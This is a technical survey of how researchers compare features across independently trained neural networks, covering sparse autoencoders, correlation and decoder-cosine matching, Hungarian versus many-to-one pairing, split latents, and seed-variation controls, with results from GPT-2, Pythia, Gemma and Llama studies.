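# Features that fail to match across independently trained models

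## Features, dictionaries and what counts as independent training

A neural network learns a task by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, and its builders do not choose which patterns it learns to recognise. Two networks that learn the same task separately might recognise the same patterns or different ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, investigate this by breaking each network's activity into features and looking for a counterpart of each feature in the other network. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to one recognisable thing in the input, such as a curve in a photograph or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in a text. Many features have a counterpart, but some do not. Unmatched features are harder to interpret, because a comparison can fail to match a feature even when both networks have it.

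### Neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called activations. Researchers treat this list as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number, so that they can measure angles and distances between the model's internal states. The residual stream, the vector that runs from layer to layer, has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still used in many experiments. Each layer also contains neurons, units that each output one number, and early studies compared networks neuron by neuron.

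In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on the same photographs, changing only the seed, the random starting point of training. All four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. The researchers then paired each unit in one network with the unit in the same layer of another network whose activity correlated with it best. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated almost perfectly and the worst at around 0.3. The networks reliably learned a common core of features, but some rarer features appeared in one network and in no single unit of the other. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) applied a stricter test, which was whether groups of units in two such networks span the same space of activity. They found very low similarity in almost all the convolutional layers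 they examined.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models that differed only in seed and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four. They counted a neuron as universal if its best correlations exceeded those from a randomly rotated copy of the layer by more than 0.5 on average. Only 1.23% of neurons in GPT-2 medium and 4.16% in GPT-2 small passed. The percentage depends heavily on the threshold. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) ran a similar count on GPT-2 small late in training and found 5.7% at a threshold of 0.5, 11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6.

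These numbers are now of historical interest, because neurons turned out to be a poor unit to count. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argued in *Toy Models of Superposition* that features correspond to directions in activation space, which may or may not line up with neurons. If feature $i$ has direction $W_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the activation is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$ In the familiar example from word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

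A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues called superposition. In a space of $n$ dimensions, only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with $n$. A network can store one feature along each of these directions, with some interference, since any active feature then looks a little like several others being faintly active. The interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all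 five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to explain mixed neurons, since a model with more features than neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each feature. Two models could therefore have exactly the same features but distribute them across neurons so differently that hardly any neurons match. Even if only 1% to 5% of neurons are universal, the models could still share many features.

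Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions of "feature" and leaned towards one on which a feature is a property of the input that any sufficiently large network will reliably give its own neuron. Under that definition, large models share features by definition, so a feature that one has and another lacks would be close to a contradiction. Work on unmatched features needs the looser usage, in which a feature is a direction that responds to one recognisable thing, whether or not other models also have it.

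### Sparse autoencoders

If a model packs its features into a smaller space, researchers need a way to unpack them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active units out of a very large set. It descends from decades of work on sparse coding, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out in their survey. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a longer list $z$:

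$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The autoencoder learns the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. The matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is that latent's decoder vector, the direction it adds to the activation when it is active. Together, the latents make up the dictionary. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents, about 170 per dimension of the residual stream.

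Training minimises the reconstruction loss $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. This loss alone is not enough to find meaningful features, because with so many latents there are endless ways to rebuild a vector, most of them meaningless. Researchers therefore assume that features are sparse, so the right decomposition uses few latents at a time. Two rules for enforcing sparsity are the most common.

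The older rule adds a penalty on the total activity of the latents, known as an L1 penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

A larger $\lambda$ reduces the number of active latents but also weakens those that remain. Suppose a single latent with a decoder vector of length 1 accounts for an activation, and its correct strength is $a$. The loss is then $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. The latent is therefore too weak by $\lambda/2$, and a feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ does not appear in the dictionary's output.

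The TopK rule avoids the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the others to zero, an idea that goes back to Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}))$$

With TopK, the loss is just the reconstruction error, and the researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of tuning $\lambda$. Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed activations better than the L1 version at equal sparsity, and that the gap widened as dictionaries grew.

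Either way, a latent is an estimate of a feature, and it can be a bad one even when the dictionary reconstructs activations well. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and have no structure. Some latents also die during training, meaning they never activate again. Up to 90% did so in Gao's runs without countermeasures. Dictionaries also lose information that the model uses. When the same team replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-latent autoencoder, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

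### What an unmatched latent can mean

To compare two dictionaries, a researcher picks a measure of similarity and a threshold. Two latents, one from each dictionary, match if their similarity is above the threshold, and a latent with no match is called unmatched. A latent may be unmatched because the other model has the feature but its dictionary missed it, because the other model has the concept in a different form, or because it lacks the concept.

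A dictionary can lack latents for concepts that the model certainly has. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The model could name all the London boroughs when asked, but the largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, had latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had a latent depended largely on how often it came up in the training text. For example, common chemical elements nearly always had one, while rare elements did not. The team estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion living latents before it gets its own. A smaller dictionary may still represent the concept by combining broader latents, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City.

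The same three dictionaries also differ from one another. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary splits into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger two also have a group of earthquake latents with no analogue near San Francisco in the smallest. All three dictionaries come from one model, so differences between models cannot explain these mismatches. Changing only the autoencoder's seed can also produce unmatched latents, although *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that the unstable latents fall within regions of activation space that do recur.

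A concept can also take a different form in the other model, and there is no reason to expect its directions in the two models to be similar. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. If we apply an invertible linear transformation to a model's word vectors and the inverse to the weights that read them, every direction changes but the model behaves exactly as before. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by fitting one dictionary to four language models from different families and giving each latent a separate decoder vector in each model.

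Models may also divide the same information among their units differently. Li and colleagues imagined one network that represents human faces with six units and another that uses five. One-to-one matching would find good matches for five of the six units and pair the sixth with an almost unrelated unit, even though both networks represent the same information about faces.

An unmatched feature shows a difference in what the two models represent only if the other model lacks the concept. Such a feature is idiosyncratic, but the label is safe only after the other explanations have been ruled out. Real models come with no list of shared and exclusive concepts to check the label against. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) generated artificial activations from a known list of such concepts. Their crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two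 models at once, still labelled some shared concepts as exclusive.

The distinction matters when, for example, an auditor has found a direction in one model that activates on deceptive text and wants the same detector for a second model. If the second model's dictionary missed the feature, a bigger dictionary may find it. If the second model represents the concept in another form, the auditor needs a way to translate between the two forms. If the second model lacks the concept, neither approach will work.

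### Degrees of independence

How informative a match or a gap is also depends on how separate the two training runs were. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if their training began from independent random weights, even if they saw identical data or one learned from the other's outputs. That suits the paper's purpose of tracing where a model's weights came from, but it is too broad for asking whether models converge on the same features. For that question, it helps to think of independence as a matter of degree.

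The smallest change between independently trained models is a new random seed. Gurnee and colleagues chose to vary the seed for that reason, expecting larger changes to leave the models with less in common. Changes to the training data or architecture are larger, and experiments can vary them one at a time. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares seven image models that share an architecture and training objective but learned from different datasets, and finds that the choice of dataset made little difference to how far their internal dimensions recurred in other models. Narrow data did matter in a separate set of four models, where the one trained on faces alone scored 0.056 on the study's measure of universality, against 0.102 to 0.106 for those trained on varied objects.

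The large developers all train on much of the public web, mostly with similar architectures, so their models tend to share mistakes, even though every part of training could in principle differ between developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company or with the same base architecture, but the more accurate models had correlated errors even across companies and architectures. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and names overlapping training text and similar fine-tuning on human feedback as possible causes. Both studies compare answers, which models can reach by different internal means,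 but their results still make it hard to treat models from three companies as three independent samples.

Distillation, in which one model trains on text written by another, weakens independence further without leaving a trace in the starting weights. Models fine-tuned from a common base are not independent at all. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model's weights, so most of what the new model shares with the original is carried over from it. Zhu and colleagues could still detect that Llemma, a mathematics model, came from Llama 2 even after a further 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. Their method relies on the order of units within a layer being arbitrary, so if the most similar units of two models sit in the same positions, a common origin is the only plausible reason.

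A model's name doesn't reliably show which models it was derived from. The same tests show that Meta's Llama 3.2 3B began as a cut-down version of Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, one of the models that Jiralerspong and Bricken study, depends on two families because it is a Qwen base model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its own larger model.

A match between a model and its fine-tuned copy is not evidence of convergence, but any mismatch must come from the fine-tuning. A match between models from different developers is evidence of convergence, though weaker than it would be if the models had not trained on much of the same web text. Mismatches between these models are harder to explain, because they could come from the data, the architecture, the fine-tuning or chance.

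The natural abstraction hypothesis is a more ambitious explanation of why features match, and its main rival is shared text. It holds that, because of how the world is structured, a wide range of learning systems will settle on roughly the same summaries of it, which are also the concepts people use (Wentworth, 2021, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*). For example, only a tiny part of the detail in a tree matters from far away. Human values concern things like trees and other people, so if the hypothesis holds, models will share the concepts in which people frame their values, and what researchers learn about those concepts in one model may carry over to the next. In an earlier post, *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems ends up with a simple internal representation of human values, and suggested translating that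 representation from one system into its successors. How far models converge is in dispute, as Ognev and colleagues note, and even people with near-identical brains categorise colour and law differently. Systems that share a concept may also have different attitudes to it. Wentworth gave only about a 10% chance that predictive training would lead all the way to a system that acts on human values, and Templeton and colleagues, who found latents for deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, warn that knowing about lies is different from telling them.

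## Matching latents between separately trained dictionaries

The most direct way to look for shared features is to train a dictionary on each model separately and pair up the latents afterwards. A researcher runs the same text through both models and records how strongly each latent is active on each token. The researcher then computes a similarity for every pair of latents across the two models, chooses a partner for each latent, applies a threshold and counts the unmatched latents. Most of these steps have several reasonable options, and the count depends heavily on which ones the researcher picks.

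### Measures of similarity

For two different models, the usual measure is the Pearson correlation of activations. If a latent in model A has activation $a_t$ on token $t$, and a latent in model B has activation $b_t$ on the same token, their correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(b_t - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_t - \bar{b})^2}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are averages over all the tokens. The correlation is 1 if the two latents rise and fall in exact proportion and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It uses only activations, so it doesn't matter if the two models have different numbers of dimensions or store the concept along different directions. Wang and colleagues preferred activations to weights for a further reason, which is that activations describe what a unit does with the inputs it actually receives.

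The main alternative is the cosine similarity of decoder vectors. For decoder vectors $d$ and $e$,

$$\cos(d, e) = \frac{d \cdot e}{\|d\|\,\|e\|}$$

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A researcher can compute it from the dictionaries alone, without running any text, so a rare latent is as easy to compare as a common one. However, the two vectors have to lie in the same space. Dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model meet this condition, but dictionaries from different models do not. The residual stream of Google's Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries and that of Gemma-2-9B has 3,584, so a cosine between them isn't even defined. Equal sizes don't solve the problem. The forum post *Features of SAEs are universal* reports that when two transformers differ only in seed, their residual streams are related by a rotation that is statistically indistinguishable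 from a random one. To use cosines across models, researchers first need a stitching map, a linear map fitted to carry activations from one model's space into the other's, and any error in the map then lowers the cosines.

A cosine similarity should also be compared with a baseline, because the closest of many random directions will be somewhat similar by chance. In 768 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with the closest of 32,768 other random directions. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* therefore compares every score with the score a random dictionary would get.

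Decoder similarity and co-activation can disagree completely. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical decoder vectors and never be active together, or perpendicular decoder vectors and always be active together, even if both dictionaries reconstruct the model's activations perfectly. In the first case, for instance, one latent could add a direction on French text while the other adds it on German text.

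In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether removing matched latents changes a model's output in similar ways. Li used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, trained five dictionaries from different seeds in each of three set-ups, and paired their latents by decoder cosine. For each pair, Li subtracted one latent's contribution from the model's activations, separately subtracted its partner's, and compared the resulting changes in the output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the set-up. These figures include weak pairs, since Li gave every latent a partner and set no minimum cosine.

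Li also derived a cheaper test, which compares what the two latents add at the layer itself. If $c$ is the cosine of their decoder vectors, $\rho$ is the cosine between their two lists of activations and $s$ is the ratio of their strengths, the error is

$$1 + s^2 - 2sc\rho$$

and the test predicts a pass if this is at most 0.25. It predicted the wrong outcome for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images. For latents with identical directions and equal strengths, the error is $2 - 2\rho$, so $\rho$ has to be at least 0.875. For latents that are rarely active, $\rho$ is almost the same as the Pearson correlation. A pair with a correlation of 0.7 would have an error of 0.6 and fail clearly, even though many researchers would call a similarity of 0.7 a match.

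### Pairing rules

Suppose that two models have dictionaries of three latents each, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| A3 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Many-to-one pairing pairs each latent in A with the most similar latent in B, even if that latent is already paired with another. A1 and A2 are both paired with B1, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.70, and A3 is paired with B3, with a correlation of 0.22. If a match requires a correlation of at least 0.7, two of the three latents in A match.

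Under one-to-one pairing, each latent in B can have only one partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity, which here is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.79. A2 now has a correlation of 0.65 with its partner, which falls below the threshold, so only one of the three latents matches. The unmatched share rises from a third to two thirds, although the models, dictionaries, text and threshold are the same.

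Many-to-one pairing also gives a different answer if we start from B. B2's best partner is A2, at 0.65, and B3's is A3, at 0.22, so only B1 matches.

Many-to-one pairing works well for checking whether a feature has any counterpart in the other model. It is quick to compute, and it allows for the possibility that A1 and A2 are two halves of something that B1 covers alone. Because it gives each latent the most favourable result possible, Ognev and colleagues use it as an upper bound on what one-to-one pairing could achieve. However, a single broad latent in B can match hundreds of latents in A and make the dictionaries look more alike than they are.

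One-to-one pairing prevents this, and it gives the same result in either direction when the dictionaries are equal in size. It suits comparisons where each latent should have exactly one counterpart. EleutherAI, a research group, used the Hungarian algorithm this way on dictionaries that differed only in seed. However, the algorithm maximises total similarity, so it will pair a latent with its second-best match if that raises the total. When the dictionaries are equal in size, it also pairs every latent, however poor the fit, as with A3 and B3, so a count of matches is meaningless without a similarity threshold.

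Researchers often report several measures of matching. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) gives the average cosine between each latent and its best partner, the fraction of latents whose best partner exceeds 0.7, and a stricter count of "shared features". A latent counts as shared only if the Hungarian algorithm assigns it the same partner using the encoder vectors as it does using the decoder vectors, and both similarities exceed 0.7.

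The choice of matching rule can change a study's conclusion. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five dictionaries on TinyStories-1M, a tiny model of children's stories, and tested whether the dictionaries disagreed more on stories about family than on stories about animals. The difference was 6.9 standard errors from zero when measured by the share of latents with a common nearest neighbour, but 1.1 with the Hungarian algorithm, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The team points out that the two rules estimate different quantities, so neither result is an error, but either one alone would mislead a reader. There is no agreed standard for matching yet. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* cites a benchmark of correspondence methods, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, as under review in 2026.

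### Results for Pythia, Gemma and Llama models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied activation correlation and many-to-one pairing to several open language models. The main comparisons were Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, and Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B. They also compared two Gemma models with their fine-tuned versions and ran two controls. The method needs both models to split text into the same tokens, so each comparison stays within one developer's family of models, which limits how independent the two models are.

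The team ran web text through both models, 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models, 22,500 for Gemma and 10,000 for Llama. They then applied four filters to the pairs:

- They dropped pairs with a correlation below 0.1.
- They dropped pairs in which a latent's five strongest activations included a space, a line break, a padding token or common punctuation.
- They dropped pairs whose five strongest tokens had no word in common.
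- They removed many-to-one pairs, so that no two of the remaining latents shared a partner.

Filtering left between 10% and 30% of pairs, typically about 20%. The filter that removed the most pairs varied. For layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B and layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents in each dictionary, removing many-to-one pairs reduced the number of pairs from 4,214 to 3,553. For layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 1 of Pythia-160m, the same step reduced the number from 26,578 to 5,853 out of 32,768, so most of the Pythia-70m latents had the same match as another latent.

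Lan and colleagues then measured how similarly the surviving latents were arranged in the two models, using singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). SVCCA reduces each model's set of decoder vectors to its main directions of variation, then finds the linear combinations of those directions that correlate best across the paired latents. The score is the average of these correlations, with a maximum of 1.

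Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.70, while randomly shuffled pairs scored 0.009. Almost all the layer pairs in the Pythia and Gemma comparisons scored significantly above chance, except those involving the first layer. Most groups of latents for a single category of words, such as emotions, also scored significantly above chance. On a stricter measure, which compares the distances between latents within each model, the same two Gemma layers scored only 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. A linear map can therefore largely align the spaces of the retained latents, but the distances between latents differ considerably from one model to the other.

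The SVCCA score is calculated only from the decoder vectors of the retained pairs, so it gives no information about the latents that the filters removed. In the comparison of Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, the calculation left out 12,831 latents in each dictionary, and the score would have been the same whether all of them had counterparts or none did. The random baseline has the same limitation because it shuffles the same retained latents. The filters can also raise the score. Lan and colleagues report that removing the punctuation pairs raised the scores significantly, and that removing many-to-one pairs raised one Pythia score from 0.03 to 0.35.

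Some of the other 80% of latents failed for reasons that have little to do with whether a counterpart exists, so they can't all be counted as missing from the other model. Lan and colleagues give the example of a latent that is most active on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" A language model gathers information about earlier words at later positions, so this latent might respond to names, but the filter would remove it for being active on punctuation. The team acknowledge that they can't tell whether the remaining latents reflect real differences between the models or the limits of sparse autoencoders.

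The team's results depended heavily on which dictionaries they used. With downloaded Pythia dictionaries trained on about 8 billion tokens, 20% to 30% of pairs survived. With dictionaries they trained themselves on 100 million tokens, only 2% to 4% did. This also makes one of the controls hard to interpret. The team trained dictionaries on a copy of Pythia-70m with random weights and compared them with dictionaries from the real model. Only 1% of pairs survived, with very low SVCCA scores. They take this as evidence that their main results reflect what the models learned. They are probably right, but the 1% should be compared with the 2% to 4% from equally small training runs, and that gap is much narrower than the one between 1% and 20%.

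### Tokenizers, rare latents and layer depth

Models from different developers usually have different tokenizers, so they have no common list of tokens over which to compute a correlation. Jiralerspong and Bricken solved this for their crosscoders by matching stretches of text. Suppose one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other reads it as "198" and "9". The algorithm compares "1989" with "198" and, because they differ, adds the next token to the shorter side. Both sides now contain "1989", so the algorithm pairs the activations at the last token of each stretch, which Jiralerspong and Bricken hoped would summarise the whole stretch. Ognev and colleagues extended the method to four models at once.

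On 1,000 sample texts, the algorithm fully aligned 992 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 991 for GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Most of the failures were chat texts, often with emoji or curly quotation marks. After a failure, the algorithm skips the rest of the text. These losses are small, but the algorithm also discards every token in a stretch except the last, which is a more serious problem for matching. A latent active on "198" but not on the "9" that ends the stretch would look inactive, and its correlation with a true counterpart would fall.

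Rare latents are a problem even with identical tokenizers. If a latent is active on one token in 100,000 and its activations are spread evenly through the text, there is about an 80% chance that it will never be active in a sample of 22,500 tokens, which leaves its correlation with every other latent undefined. If it is active exactly once, it will correlate perfectly with any latent in the other dictionary that is active only on that token, so a small sample can create false matches as well as hide true ones. Lan and colleagues repeated one comparison with 90,000 tokens and got similar SVCCA scores, which suggests that the smaller sample was large enough for the common latents. But a latent active on one token in 100,000 would still have about a 40% chance of never being active in the larger sample.

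Rare and weak latents also account for much of the disagreement between dictionaries. Suvorikova and colleagues compared dictionaries that differed only in seed, using three small language models and two dictionary sizes for each. They ranked latents by energy, the average of their squared activation. The strongest latents, which together held half of the energy, accounted for 16% to 29% of the total mismatch, while the weakest, which held only a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40%. Their confidence intervals also became unreliable when a few rare documents had a large effect on the estimates. Researchers therefore have the least data on the latents that are most likely to go unmatched.

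The choice of layers also affects which latents match. A concept might appear in the third layer of one model and the seventh layer of another, so comparing the wrong layers would miss it. Lan and colleagues compared layer 3 of Pythia-70m, which has 6 layers, with layers 1 to 11 of Pythia-160m, which has 12. The number of surviving pairs ranged from 3,225 with layer 3 to 6,762 with layer 7, or from 10% to 21% of the dictionary. Middle layers generally had the highest SVCCA scores with other middle layers. A latent with no match in one layer should therefore count as unmatched only in that layer until the researcher has tried the others.

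Decoder cosines become unreliable across layers even within a single model, because each layer's dictionary learns to reconstruct a different distribution of activations. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, avoid decoder vectors for this reason. They describe each latent by the tokens on which it is most active, look up the model's activations on those tokens in one reference layer, and measure the distance between the two latents' sets of activations. Two latents can then be close even if they are never active on the same tokens, as long as their tokens have similar activations in the reference layer. They found this more accurate than matching by decoder vectors.

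### Dictionary size and split latents

If two dictionaries differ in size, one-to-one matching leaves some latents in the larger one unmatched. In Lan and colleagues' comparison, the Llama 3 dictionary has 65,536 latents and the Llama 3.1 dictionary has 32,768, so at least half of the Llama 3 latents would be unmatched even if the two models were identical.

Larger dictionaries also split latents, as with the eleven San Francisco latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. Suvorikova and colleagues work out how far this lowers the similarity. Suppose a latent in A has activation $z$, and B has several latents that divide the same activity between them, so that exactly one of them is active with strength $z$ whenever the latent in A is active. If $m$ is the average of $z^2$ over all the text and $m_i$ is the part of that average that falls to the $i$-th latent in B, then the similarity of their activations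 (a correlation without subtracting the averages) is

$$\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m \cdot m_i}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

If the latent splits into two equal parts, each part has a similarity of 0.71 with the original, which just passes a threshold of 0.7. With three equal parts the similarity is 0.58, and with eleven it is 0.30. In both cases, none of the parts would match under either pairing rule, although B contains everything that A does. If the split is uneven, with 90% of the energy in one part and 10% in the other, the similarities are 0.95 and 0.32. The large part matches, and the small one looks like a feature that only model B has.

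A related problem is absorption, in which a general latent stops activating on cases that a more specific latent covers. A latent for cities might not activate on "Paris" because a separate Paris latent already encodes that Paris is a city. If the general latent loses 30% of its energy to absorption, its similarity to an intact counterpart in the other dictionary is 0.84 by the same calculation. Jin, Wang and colleagues report in *C²R* that splitting and absorption are both widespread in large dictionaries. They attribute both to training that treats each sample separately, so nothing makes the autoencoder use the same latent for the same concept across samples.

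One way to handle split latents is to let a latent match several others and measure how much of it each match accounts for. Suvorikova and colleagues do this with optimal transport, a method for moving weight from one set of points to another at the lowest total cost. Each latent's weight is its share of its dictionary's energy, and the cost of moving weight between two latents is higher the less similar their activations are. If a latent in A has split into three in B, its weight ideally spreads over the three in proportion to their energy. The total cost measures how poorly the two dictionaries match.

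In two of the TinyStories-1M dictionaries, for example, a latent from one and a latent from the other were both most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost all of the first latent's weight (98.75%) went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight, and the rest came from other latents. Under a one-to-one rule, this pair would have to count as either a match or a mismatch. The percentages depend on the text and the algorithm's settings, and they do not prove that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the model's output.

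## Separating differences between models from noise in the dictionaries

Suppose that 40% of the latents in a dictionary for model A have no match in a dictionary for model B. To interpret that number, the researcher needs to know how many latents would fail to match if the two models were identical. The researcher can measure this by training a second dictionary on model A, with the same text and settings but a different seed, and comparing it with the first using the same matching rule. Both dictionaries describe the same activations, so any mismatch must come from dictionary training. If 35% of latents fail to match in this control, the two models may hardly differ, but if only 5% fail, something other than dictionary training must explain most of the 40%.

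### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this control on Llama 3 8B. They trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on one of the model's feedforward networks (the part of each layer that contains the neurons). Under the strict rule, which requires a latent's encoder and decoder vectors to give the same match, only 30% of the latents were shared. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents, the figure was 42%.

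Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose found that a curve levelling off above zero fitted the decline much better than one falling to zero.

Some unmatched latents look meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and an automatically written description predicted where it was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The partner the algorithm found had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. If the second dictionary had come from a different model, a researcher could easily have concluded that that model doesn't track country names in citations.

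The share of matching latents depends on how the dictionaries were built. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell as they added latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. Dictionaries with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK dictionaries, even at equal sparsity. This fits earlier results on GPT-2 small, where L1 dictionaries had shown little instability. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that 94% of latents had a match with a cosine above 0.7 in another dictionary of the same size. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, also found that standard L1 dictionaries learned similar features from different seeds. However, features differed a lot between seeds in dictionaries trained only to preserve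 the model's final output, and not to rebuild its activations.

Very small dictionaries are the most consistent across seeds. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that dictionaries of 15 latents, trained on a 7-billion-parameter model with five different seeds, matched at an average rate of 93.3%. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of latents that matched across seeds fell from 91.8% with 512 latents to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, although the largest dictionaries also had twice as many active latents.

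### How often a latent reappears

A comparison of two dictionaries can't show whether an unmatched latent is a one-off or was just unlucky. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a team at the company T-Tech estimated this for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. They then took one dictionary as the anchor and counted how many of the other $N = 95$ contained a match for each of its latents. If $e_i$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ in the anchor and $e_j^{(k)}$ is the decoder vector of latent $j$ in dictionary $k$, the estimated reappearance probability is

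$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(e_i, e_j^{(k)}\right) \geq 0.7\right\}$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if dictionary $k$ has a match and 0 if it doesn't. A latent with matches in 19 of the 95 dictionaries has a reappearance probability of 0.2.

The average was about 0.75. Many latents reappeared in nearly every dictionary, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between. The team called a latent stable if its probability was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. The shares varied a lot with the type of dictionary:

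| Dictionary type | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

Variance explained is the share of the variation in the model's activations that the dictionary reproduces. JumpReLU is a variant that learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. With about 60 active latents, the L1 dictionary had almost no unstable latents but reproduced the activations less well than TopK. Poorer reconstruction can't fully explain this stability, because the L1 dictionary with 91 active latents reconstructed the activations almost as well as the TopK dictionary with 32 and had about a ninth as many unstable latents. A researcher who switches to L1 will see fewer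 mismatches caused by chance but may miss more features, because L1 leaves more of the variation unexplained.

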